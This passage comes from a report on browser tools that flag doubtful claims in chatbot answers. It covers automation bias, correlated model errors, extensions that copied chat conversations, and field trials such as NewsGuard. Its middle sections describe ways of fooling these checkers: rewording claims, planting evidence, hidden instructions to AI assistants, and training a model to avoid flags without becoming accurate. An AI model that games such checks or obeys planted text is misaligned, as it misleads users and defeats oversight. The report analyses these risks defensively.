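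Users of an annotator would get worse feedback than this. A user who checks a flagged claim finds out whether the flag was false, but one who leaves an unflagged claim unchecked never finds out if the annotator missed an error. Users will therefore tend to learn that the flags are unreliable, but not that unflagged claims can be wrong. An annotator could correct this by occasionally prompting the user to check an unflagged claim.

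Training has some effect. In a second experiment described by Skitka, 144 students used the flight simulator, alone or with a partner. Those told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify instructions followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid failed to announce them. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. That last result is evidence against relying on a standing reminder such as "check important claims", although a plain disclaimer seemed to help people with the LSAT questions.

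Broader education may help too. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove this from their comparison. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

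Friction means making people do something before they can accept the aid's output. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces overreliance. An annotator could do this by hiding its marks until the reader has picked out the claims that seem doubtful. But the people who guessed cities also gave their own answer first, and the overconfident AI still misled them. Readers in a hurry might turn this feature off. Developers would also have to avoid making the checking itself harder, since the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that extra effort at that stage makes people leave errors in place.

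### Comparison with readers who have no annotator

Another reply is that imperfect aids should be compared with having no aid, and many do well by that standard. The students with the flight monitor responded correctly more often overall, and the pathologists' estimates improved. Even people who worked with a miscalibrated AI improved on their first answers. But people did about as well without ChatGPT's fact-checks as with them.

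An annotator's effect also depends on how carefully the person would otherwise have read, so the same tool could help a careless reader and harm a careful one. As an invented example that leaves out the effect of false flags, suppose an annotator flags half of all errors and a reader corrects 60% of those, or 30 out of every 100 errors overall. A reader who used to correct 15 on their own would now correct more, even if they stopped checking everything else. But a reader who used to correct 50 would have to keep finding at least 40% of the unflagged errors to do as well as before.

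The students without a flight monitor noticed about 97% of the events that the monitor failed to announce to the other group. They were like very careful readers, so using the monitor could make such students much less attentive. Few of the chatbot users in Warren and colleagues' survey were that careful. The risk is greater for people who do check, such as the participants in the medical experiment, who clicked fewer links when they had a diagram with scores to study.

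## Can an annotator be manipulated or turned against its user?

Yes, the company behind the answering model, people who publish web pages, the annotator's own maker and other software in the browser can all influence what an annotator shows. Researchers have shown that planted evidence can mislead automated fact-checkers. The best-documented harm is to privacy. Browser extensions with millions of users have copied people's conversations with chatbots, and one of them advertised a feature that checked chatbot replies for suspicious links.

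### One claim, two verdicts

The easiest annotators to influence are those that score wording. The Chrome Web Store page for LLM BS Detector lists the phrases that the extension flags, so anyone can work out how it would treat the same false claim written in two ways:

- "I think the bridge opened in July 1938."
- "The bridge opened in July 1938."

The extension would flag "I think" in yellow and leave the other sentence unmarked, although both dates are wrong. It would also flag "I think the bridge opened in July 1940", which is right. An answering model could therefore avoid the yellow flag by leaving out "I think". The extension flags "according to the docs" in red when no link follows, so adding a link should remove that flag even if the linked page doesn't support the claim.

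The extension's optional fact check sends the whole message to a second model, whose output should depend more on the date than on the phrasing. Confident wording could still affect that output, because the model receives both.

AI Credibility Visualizer has a different weakness, since its colours depend on the answering model's own evidence codes. Kunkun's rules mark a claim red when it is time-sensitive and the model did not search for it, orange when the model may be relying on outdated memory, and green when the sources are strong. A model could therefore turn 1938 green simply by misjudging its evidence.

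The display makes this hard to notice. The extension hides the raw codes to make the text easier to read, and its simple mode shows a badge such as "Verified" instead. A more accurate label would be "The AI rates its own evidence as strong."

### Training a model to please an annotator

If an annotator became popular, a chatbot's developer might train it to get fewer flags. Whether its answers also became more truthful would depend on the easiest way to avoid flags.

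| What the annotator rewards | How a model could score better without being more accurate |
|---|---|
| Few hedges | State everything plainly |
| High stated confidence | State higher numbers |
| The same answer on every rerun | Repeat one answer, right or wrong |
| References that exist | Cite real works that don't support the claim |
| Claims that web pages support | Make fewer specific claims, or only claims that are easy to find |

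Training a model against a hedge scanner would probably improve only its score. Training against a tool that searches for evidence leaves less room to raise the score without improving the answers, because fixing an error, such as changing 1938 to 1940, is often the simplest way to pass. An existence check falls in between. It would discourage a model from inventing papers such as Hallworth and Preece's, which is a real improvement, but the model might still cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim.

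Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and an annotator flags 16 of the wrong claims and 16 of the true ones. The developer trains the model until only the 16 flags on true claims remain. If the model corrected the 16 flagged errors and the annotator didn't flag the corrections, four errors are left. If the model only reworded those errors so that the annotator no longer flagged them, all 20 are left. The user sees the same 16 flags either way. The annotator caught 80% of the errors before the training but catches none of the remaining ones, so any error rate its maker published before then is out of date.

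Few developers would bother to make their models evade today's small extensions, such as LLM BS Detector, whose store page listed one user. They would have more reason to if an annotator became popular. Evasion could also arise unintentionally. If people gave better ratings to answers with fewer flags, and a company trained its model on those ratings, the model would learn to avoid flags.

A company could find out whether its model had become more truthful by using the annotator only for testing, not for training. It would also need people to check some unflagged claims, because reworded errors end up among them.

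### Pages written to mislead a checker

Someone can mislead an annotator that searches for evidence by publishing pages that appear to support a false claim. Researchers call this evidence poisoning. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) reports an attack on automated fact-checkers that was about equally effective with three different retrieval models at a poisoning rate of 1%. A small amount of planted material can matter because a checker reads only the passages that seem most relevant to the claim.

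*GPE* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how quickly a checker's accuracy falls as its evidence gets worse. It keeps each claim and its correct verdict the same, replaces or supplements the genuine documents with a growing share of misleading ones, and tests each model at every level. Some of the planted documents keep the style of a credible source and change only the facts, so a checker can't reject them for looking like spam.

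Users would learn more from a curve showing an annotator's accuracy as the share of misleading documents rises than from a single accuracy figure. For example, two hypothetical annotators might both be right 85% of the time with clean evidence, but when a fifth of the documents are misleading, one might fall to 80% and the other to 50%. A test on clean evidence alone could not distinguish them.

Planted evidence is also most dangerous for obscure claims, on which answering models make more mistakes too. A checker might retrieve up to ten pages about a claim and go with the majority. If it found nine genuine pages and one planted page about the date of the bridge's collapse, it could still reach the right verdict. But it might find only three pages about the name of a riveter who worked on the towers, and if two of those were planted, it could reach the wrong one.

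*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six language models with five kinds of planted evidence on two sets of questions. It sorted the responses by whether the model declined to answer, repeated a planted wrong answer, or gave an answer that did not match any planted one. If an annotator's checking model declines, the tool can mark the claim as unverified, which may prompt the user to look it up. But if the model accepts the planted answer, the tool marks a false claim as supported.

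Open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answers to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4o-mini fell in the middle, sometimes declining and sometimes following the planted evidence. The model and the set of questions affected the results more than the kind of attack did. Using a cheap model to judge evidence may therefore make an annotator easier to mislead. These models are old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current one would be fooled.

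Researchers have tried several defences, which *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) surveys:

- Some systems examine whether a document really supports the claim, in addition to filtering the search results. One design by Aldahoul and Zaki divides the work among several AI agents, which analyse the claim, retrieve evidence, criticise it and reach a verdict. The design still depends on the quality of the search and the sources.
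- Others trace a corrupted answer back to the document behind it. *Needle-in-RAG* does this down to the level of individual characters. Tracing can help someone clean up a document collection, but an annotator that searches the open web can't remove a page from it.
- A further method looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, which can work even when the text looks normal. The maker of a browser extension can't use it with a closed commercial model.

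According to the survey, these defences are insufficient. The attacks they do not yet handle include some that need only a single document and others that do not target a specific question.

### Text addressed to the checking model

A web page can also contain instructions meant for an AI system rather than human readers. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft (2026), a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button contains a hidden instruction, which the assistant stores in its memory. Weeks later the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends the company named in the instruction.

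The example is fictional, but Microsoft observed numerous real attempts to plant recommendations in this way. These attempts did not necessarily succeed, and in multiple cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

These attempts target assistants that remember previous sessions. An annotator that sends each claim to a model without memory would avoid this problem. One that uses the reader's own assistant account might not, because the same planted instruction could affect both the answer and the check. The check would then agree with the answer and appear to confirm it.

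A web page that an annotator uses as evidence could contain a hidden instruction to the annotator. The annotator's maker can limit the damage by giving the checking model no memory and no ability to take actions, and by accepting only three outputs: supported, contradicted or neither. The instruction could then cause a wrong verdict at most.

### Choices that the maker controls

A tool's maker decides how much doubt triggers a flag, and users rarely see that decision. It can greatly change the results. The detection rate of AtomGPT's citation checker, for example, fell from 94% to 66% when "partial" matches did not count as flags. A company could raise the threshold to make its tool seem reassuring, or lower it to sell a more thorough paid version, without changing the underlying scores.

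A list of trusted sources gives the maker similar power. If an annotator searches only certain websites, or gives them extra weight, it can mark claims that repeat those sites' mistakes in green, and accurate pages elsewhere may have no effect on its markings. A maker with a sponsor could favour the sponsor's pages. Built-in annotation creates a clear conflict of interest, because the company that profits when people trust the answers also decides which answers to mark as doubtful. These are possible abuses, and a user who sees only coloured text would have trouble detecting them.

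Updates can change a tool after someone has decided to trust it. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default, so a maker can change the threshold, the sources or the judge model overnight. A claim marked green one day may then be marked orange the next, even though neither the answer nor the evidence has changed.

The same channel can deliver code unrelated to annotation. If a maker sells an extension, the buyer can send an update to everyone who installed it, using the permissions they gave the previous owner. The browser doesn't have to ask those users for permission again unless the new version requires more access.

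A browser extension's good reputation offers limited protection. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installations (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*). Researchers had found that it could harvest data, and it was sending the domains people visited to an outside server. That case did not involve chatbot conversations, but others did.

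### Extensions that copied AI conversations

An annotator has to read the chat page to score an answer and change the page to colour it. The same access would let it copy the conversation, alter the answer or remove warnings. The documented cases below all involve copying.

Urban VPN Proxy, the largest of them, is a free extension marketed as a privacy tool. The security company Koi found that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, added code to capture conversations on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The code intercepted messages between the browser and the service, and sent the prompts, replies and details such as the time and the model to Urban VPN's servers. It ran whether or not the VPN was connected.

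Urban VPN's "AI protection" feature was similar to an annotator in that it checked prompts for personal data and replies for suspicious links, and displayed warnings. Koi found that the extension kept copying users' chats even when the warnings were turned off. Someone who installed it for the warnings could therefore lose the privacy of every chat, including those that triggered no warning.

Koi found the same code in three related products. Their listings showed about 6.65 million users in Chrome's store and 1.38 million in Edge's, just over 8 million in total. The number of people affected is uncertain, because one person can install an extension on several browsers and not every user talks to a chatbot. Koi sells software that monitors extensions, so it benefits when such findings attract attention, but its report describes the code in enough detail for others to check.

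The company had disclosed some of this. It mentioned "ChatAI communication" on its consent screen and stated in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and outputs and disclosed prompts for marketing analytics. However, people who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated consent screen. The developer also declared in the store listing that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Koi reports that the data went to BiScience, an affiliated data broker.

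On 3 December 2026, a federal court in California registered a proposed class action, Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security, according to *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (Antipov, 2026). The company denies secretly collecting conversations. Antipov adds that it is not publicly known how much data the company passed to others, or on what terms.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* identified two other extensions that posed as AI tools by imitating a legitimate chatbot sidebar. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they sent out ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs every 30 minutes. Microsoft's security researchers found activity from them in more than 20,000 organisations. Later updates turned data collection back on for some users who had declined it. Some AI-controlled browsers downloaded the extensions without a person's explicit approval.

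| Extension | Users | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy and three related products | Over 8 million | AI prompts and outputs, in the privacy policy |
| Similarweb | 1 million | AI prompts, outputs and uploaded files, in a policy update of 30 December 2025 |
| Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI | 600,000 | "Anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" |
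| AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude, and more | 300,000 | "Anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" |
| Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain | About 100,000 | No data collection |

Unlike the others, Similarweb is an established company that measures web traffic. It had been able to monitor AI conversations since May 2025, and on 1 January 2026 it added a pop-up that made the collection explicit. Stayfocusd, with 600,000 users, also collected AI conversations. John Tuckner of Secure Annex, the security firm that identified both, expects more developers to add such code to make money. An annotator's maker could be tempted to do the same, particularly if few users would pay for the tool.

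The practice, known as prompt poaching, continued in 2026. The security company Expel wrote in a post that it had handled several dozen incidents in a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Sound Alarm Over “Prompt Poaching” Browser Extensions* dates the post to 24 March. In July, ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms* described how the extension SecondBrain sent prompts and replies from nine AI platforms to its maker.

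Even a trustworthy annotator shares the browser with other extensions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers demonstrated that a single extension could take over the AI features of Chrome, Edge, Opera Neon, Comet and Claude in Chrome, and that some of the demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data. The extension needed only the permissions that people usually give an ad blocker, according to Loupia's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (2026). The researchers tested AI assistants, not annotators, and did not report an attack on real users. But an extension that can edit a chat page could presumably also erase an annotator's flags or turn them green.

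### How the extension stores responded

The stores' approval marks did not protect users. Seven of the eight Urban VPN listings carried a "Featured" badge, and so did the larger of the two fake AI tools. Google requires its staff to review an extension before it gets the badge, according to documentation quoted by Koi. Urban VPN Proxy was still available with its badge when Koi published its findings in December 2025, more than five months after the update.

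The browser stores removed the extensions unevenly. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reported that, by 18 December, Urban VPN's extensions appeared to be gone from Chrome's store, but those that Koi had identified in Edge's store were still available. Google removed the badge from the larger of the two fake AI tools but left both available for download. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later found that neither was available.

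Google then tightened its rules so that extensions may collect only data strictly necessary for their disclosed purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Developers must prominently disclose all collection and tell existing users if their practices change. Google began enforcing these rules on 1 August 2026.

The requirement to tell existing users addresses silent updates such as Urban VPN's, at least in principle. But Chrome Web Store's *Program Policies* already required developers to name everyone they shared user data with, and Koi points out that Google already banned transfers to data brokers. The main weakness therefore seems to have been enforcement. The new rules also allow an annotator to send chat text to another company's model when the annotator's stated purpose requires it, so users still have to trust that company.

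### Which safeguards help

An annotator that runs locally protects privacy best, because it sends out nothing that could leak. Kunkun states that AI Credibility Visualizer runs entirely in the browser, and Building Irrelevance says the same of LLM BS Detector unless the user asks for a fact check. But both tools rely on self-reported evidence and wording, the signals that an answering model can most easily change. Tools that search for evidence or consult a second model usually have to send text elsewhere. The most private annotators therefore tend to be the easiest to fool, although HalluCiteChecker shows that a citation checker can work offline with a stored catalogue.

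An online annotator can reveal less about the user by sending one claim at a time instead of the full conversation, which might include the user's name, employer and reasons for asking. A search for a bridge's opening date, for example, reveals very little.

Developers' promises about data need checking. On the store pages for AI Credibility Visualizer and LLM BS Detector, the developers declare that they will not collect or use the user's data. There is no sign that either statement is false, but SecondBrain's developer also declared that it collected nothing. Like a green badge based on the model's own evidence code, such a declaration is a self-report displayed where it looks official.

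Open code lets outsiders test such promises. AI Credibility Visualizer's code is public, and the extension is only 28 KiB, so a programmer could read it in a few hours. They would need to check the version in the store, which may differ from the public copy. Someone who inspected only the installed code of Similarweb's extension would miss part of how it works, because it loads a file from a remote server with instructions for extracting conversations from each chatbot.

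Publishing the code also lets AI companies see exactly what the annotator rewards. This does little harm if the annotator uses a list of suspicious phrases, because a company could discover the list by trial and error. For a more complex scorer, the maker could publish the code and keep the test questions private.

Narrow permissions mainly protect what the user does outside the chat. An annotator that can read only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't record visits to a bank or hospital website, but it can still copy every conversation on those three services. If users instead pasted passages into a separate page, they would expose only those passages, but they would have to remember to use the page, and it could not colour answers as they appear.

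None of these measures protects against a badly chosen threshold or planted evidence. To guard against these, users need published rates of missed errors and false flags, along with the version of the annotator, the answering model and the kind of question tested. A useful report would also include results with misleading documents in the evidence, as in *GPE*, and with reworded true and false claims. The maker would have to repeat the tests after each important update to the annotator or the answering model.

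Outside auditors can check an annotator's error rates and how it handles data. Security researchers, rather than the extension stores, exposed the Urban VPN and fake-sidebar cases, but by then the extensions had already copied conversations. Even an audit of Urban VPN Proxy in June 2025 would have found no code for collecting AI chats, because that code arrived with the July update. To prevent a similar case, auditors would have to examine each new version before the browser installed it.

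## Do these tools add an independent check that people use?

Some annotators add a partly independent check, but there is little evidence that many people use them. A second AI model often makes the same mistakes as the first, while a web search or a library catalogue tends to fail for other reasons. The store pages that give user numbers for these tools list between one and 1,000 users. The most similar field trial tested a browser extension that rates news sites and found no average effect on what people read or believed.

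### What independence is worth

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and an annotator misses a fifth of the errors. Then 2% of all claims are wrong and unflagged. Now suppose the annotator shares half of the chatbot's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same web pages, which wrongly say the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1938. It misses all the shared errors, which are 5% of all claims, and a fifth of the rest, which is another 1%. Then 6% of all claims are wrong and unflagged.

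In general, if *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the annotator also makes, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses, the share of claims that pass wrong and unflagged is

*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

In the example, the annotator still catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share with the chatbot, but sharing half the errors cuts its overall detection rate from 80% to 40%. An annotator that catches 80% of one chatbot's errors could therefore catch only 40% of another's if the second chatbot's training was closer to the annotator's, and a developer might not notice the difference.

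### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

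Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also did so more than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

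An annotator's developer would also need to know how often a second model errs on the questions that the first one gets wrong, which these figures do not show. Suppose the second model errs on half of those questions, and gives the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases. It would then confirm 30% of the first model's errors and contradict the other 70%. A tool such as NoParrot.ai, which marks a claim green when models agree, would mark that 30% green if it used only these two models.

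A second model that judges facts from memory may also know too little to help. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access. The best answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it wrote its own answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the others were the wrong rules or did not exist. An annotator that relied on one of these models could flag correct statements about Colombian law as well as miss errors.

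Kim and colleagues found both problems when they used models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. It also underrated more accurate models, rejecting correct answers to questions it would have gotten wrong. Annotation tools often use a cheap model, so the chatbot they check is probably the stronger of the two.

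Models sometimes appear to agree on an error because the test is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. Some of these cases came from faults in the test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had a similar problem with newer models. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, gave the leading models of six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. An audit found that two of the questions conflicted with their source documents and that several of the study's conclusions depended on the scoring method.

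### Checkers that fail in different places

Models share fewer mistakes when they check work against written requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made as checkers. On average, two checkers' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap has its usual meaning of shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either checker, two checkers with equal numbers of errors would each share about 28% of their errors with the other in research and 34% in coding.

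The checkers went wrong in two main ways. Some accepted work that met only part of a requirement, and some added conditions that the requirement did not mention. GPT-5.4 was especially strict about code. These differences make a second checker useful, because a lenient model and a strict one will disagree about many doubtful cases. The user then has to decide which is right.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own and those of the other five, without knowing which model had written each one. The difference remained after accounting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. An annotator that sends an answer back to the chatbot that wrote it therefore loses some of the benefit of a second opinion.

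Two checks also aren't independent if they rely on the same source. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company finances. When its developers put wrong numbers into the documents, repeated answers agreed with one another about as often as before (an agreement score of 0.59), while accuracy fell to zero. The answers agreed because each run had read the same wrong number. Similarly, an annotator that opens only the page a chatbot cites can tell whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the page is correct. Searching elsewhere helps catch such errors. Google's double-check feature did this by linking to pages that Gemini had not necessarily used.

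Searching a library catalogue to see whether a cited work exists is probably the most independent check of all. It fails when the catalogue lacks an old report or a program garbles a title, which has little to do with why a chatbot invents a reference. It can miss as many invented references and wrongly flag as many real ones as another tool, but its errors are less likely to coincide with the chatbot's own.

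Nobody has measured what share of a current chatbot's errors a browser annotator repeats. Half is a reasonable guess for a tool that asks a second model to judge facts from memory, but it is too high for a tool that compares claims with good outside evidence.

### How many people have these tools

An annotator prevents an error only if the user has the tool, the tool flags the error, and the user acts on the flag. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users have an annotator that flags 40% of errors, as in the example with shared mistakes, and they act properly on half of those flags. The tool prevents 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2% of the errors that users would otherwise accept. Users who have it avoid 20% of the errors they would otherwise accept, but the other 99% get no benefit.

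Even 1% may be optimistic, since it would mean a million installations for a chatbot with 100 million users. In June 2026 the Chrome Web Store listed one user for Glassbox, owenkleinmaier's extension for scoring chatbot replies, about two months after its latest update. LLM BS Detector's page also listed one. These are small projects by individual developers, and a few store pages can't represent the whole market. Some citation checkers run on websites, which have no public user count. But people do install browser extensions in large numbers when they want them. Urban VPN Proxy, for example, has millions of users.

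A user count also doesn't measure whether people read the marks or act on them. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), who built a fact-checking extension called Aletheia, compared it with 11 earlier extensions for detecting fake news. Only two of these had a published evaluation with users, one with 27 participants and the other with 16. Three more had only Chrome store reviews. Sallami and Aïmeur asked 250 people about Aletheia, who found it usable and thought it effective, but people's opinion of a tool is weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

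*A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes a two-week study of 32 people using Trustnet, a browser extension that shows accuracy ratings on any web page from people the user has chosen to trust. The researchers asked each participant to rate two items aday, so the study shows what recruited users thought of the tool and how they judged content, but not how many people would use it unprompted.

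### Wikimedia's "Citation Needed" extension

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, tested demand in 2024 with an experimental Chrome extension called Citation Needed. When a reader selected a short passage they doubted on a web page, the extension used ChatGPT to find relevant Wikipedia articles, pick out a matching quotation and judge whether Wikipedia supported the claim. According to the Chrome store page for *Wikipedia Citation Needed*, it also showed signs of the article's quality, such as the date of the last edit and the number of references.

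The Wikimedia Foundation hypothesized that people would use Wikipedia to verify claims elsewhere on the internet if it were available wherever they were reading. Its *Future Audiences/Experiments* lists three questions behind the test: whether people want Wikipedia's content on other sites, whether they trust it as a reliable source, and whether the tool could reach new audiences. The Foundation planned to run the test until June 2024 and, if demand was high, to turn the extension into a full product in more languages.

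The Wikimedia Foundation reported in the 2024–25 edition of its *Future Audiences* page that people already checked ChatGPT's output against other sources, including Wikipedia. It also concluded that language models could search and summarise Wikipedia with fairly high accuracy, and might help check claims made elsewhere against it.

Demand was weak. In the 2025–26 edition of *Future Audiences*, the Foundation reported a "less clear signal of demand" from the public and other platforms for Wikipedia as a second source for vetting online information. Citation Needed and two related experiments did less well than short videos and a Roblox game. The videos reached more than four million viewers between October 2024 and July 2025. The Foundation did not include usage figures for Citation Needed, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

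The Foundation suspects that people increasingly trust online personalities over authoritative sources, and that knowledge sources have become more politicised. The design may also have discouraged use. The Decoder's *Wikipedia's new Chrome extension fact-checks the web with ChatGPT* explained at the launch that users had to supply their own OpenAI API key, which most readers do not have. They also had to suspect a claim before they could check it. The Foundation similarly concluded that it might do better to choose content and show it to people than to wait for them to look for it. An annotator that marks answers automatically does not rely on users suspecting a claim first, though Glassbox's full mode still requires a key.

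The Wikimedia Foundation later reused Citation Needed's Chrome store entry for a different tool, *Wikipedia Add A Fact*, which helps people propose additions to Wikipedia. The entry listed 1,000 users in November 2026, some of whom may have installed Citation Needed and never removed it. The Firefox version, by derenrich-wmf, Navas and Maryana, had 94 users in October 2025. These numbers are tiny compared with Wikipedia's readership, even though the extension had a well-known backer.

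Wikipedia's readers seldom check its sources either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views, and about one for every 770 on phones. Readers clicked more often on short or low-quality pages, which suggests that they were looking for missing information more than verifying what they had read. People would probably respond to a flag more often than to a footnote, because a flag is a stronger prompt. Still, the low click rate is a reason not to assume that people will act on half of an annotator's flags in everyday use because they did so in an experiment.

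### The NewsGuard field trial

NewsGuard is a browser extension that puts a shield beside links to news sites in search results and social media feeds. Its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects errors and labels advertising. Sites with 60 or more get a green shield and the rest get a red one. Users can click a shield to read the reasons.

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in daily life. They surveyed a broadly representative sample of American adults in May and June 2020, offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension, and surveyed everyone again about three weeks later. In all, 3,337 people completed both surveys, and 968 participants also let the researchers record which websites they visited. The extension's free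 version ended on 1 July, so the researchers could also see what people did in the two weeks after the colours disappeared.

On average, people in the group that received the incentive did not visit measurably fewer unreliable news sites or more reliable ones. Their belief in false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement did not measurably change, nor did their belief in true statements or their trust in the media. The trial could detect changes of about 0.09 standard deviations in browsing and 0.07 in the survey answers, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

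This comparison covers everyone in the incentive group, including people who never installed NewsGuard. The paper gives inconsistent installation rates. According to its results, 95% of the group passed a first check that the extension was active, and 80% passed both that check and a later one. According to its methods section, only 57% of those who stayed in the trial had installed it. If 57% is right, the trial could have missed an effect on actual users of up to 0.09 / 0.57 = 0.16 standard deviations, which is still small.

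The extension did seem to help the tenth of participants whose news came from the least reliable sites. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension was active and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, people may have learned from the shields which sites to avoid.

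Most participants had little to gain, because more than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial. Many also saw few shields, since the typical person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. An annotator would have more chances to help chatbot users, as most of those Warren and colleagues surveyed had noticed a wrong answer in the past month.

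The shields also rate whole websites, whereas an annotator can mark single claims. Jahanbakhsh and Karger point out that reliable sites can publish inaccurate articles and unreliable sites can publish accurate ones. Someone checking when a bridge opened would learn more from a flag on the year than from a green shield on the site.

Even with these differences, the trial is a reason for caution about annotators. It lasted for weeks, let people browse as usual and recorded what they did. The experiments with highlights on AI answers did none of these things. NewsGuard's ratings came from people rather than a fallible model, and the researchers gave participants an incentive to install the extension. Of those who did, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, but the group's average behaviour did not change. People could also like an annotator for chatbots without changing what they do.

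### Marks from the company that made the chatbot

Built-in annotation can reach every user because the company can show the marks without asking anyone to install anything. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how much this matters.

| Annotator | Users who have it | Errors flagged | Flags acted on | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension with shared errors | 1% | 40% | 50% | 0.2% |
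| Extension with no shared errors | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Popular extension with shared errors | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Weak built-in annotation | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The weak built-in version prevents ten times as many errors as the first extension, even though it flags half as many and users ignore nine in ten of its flags. Making an extension fully independent only doubles its effect while so few people have it.

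The company also has better access to information. It can read the model's activations and token probabilities, see which documents the model used, and compare the marks with complaints from many users. It doesn't need to send the conversation to another business, so users avoid the privacy risks of an extra extension.

The drawback is that the company checks its own model's answers. Marks based on the model's own signals or judgement will tend to miss mistakes the model is confident about. Checking answers against a web search avoids some of this problem, but the company still decides how many warnings customers see, and it can remove the feature, as Google seems to have done with its coloured highlights.

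An outside annotator can apply one standard to chatbots from several companies, and none of those companies can switch it off directly. It can also use a different model and different sources from the chatbot's. But it usually has only the text on the page to work from, its maker may have little money for testing, and users have to trust one more company.

Built-in and independent tools can support each other. A chatbot company could give outside tools token probabilities or a list of retrieved documents, although the leading companies now offer developers less of this information than before. Outside testers could also use an independent annotator to find errors that the built-in marks miss, and publish the results. If the testers worked carefully and the company responded, the annotator would benefit even people who had never installed it.

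### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with people who oversee AI as part of their work. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, as mentioned in the first section, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

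High-risk systems include many AI systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The law does not require an annotator, and asking people to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about automation errors did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. This rule adds a second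 check, but two people who see the same misleading match could make the same mistake.

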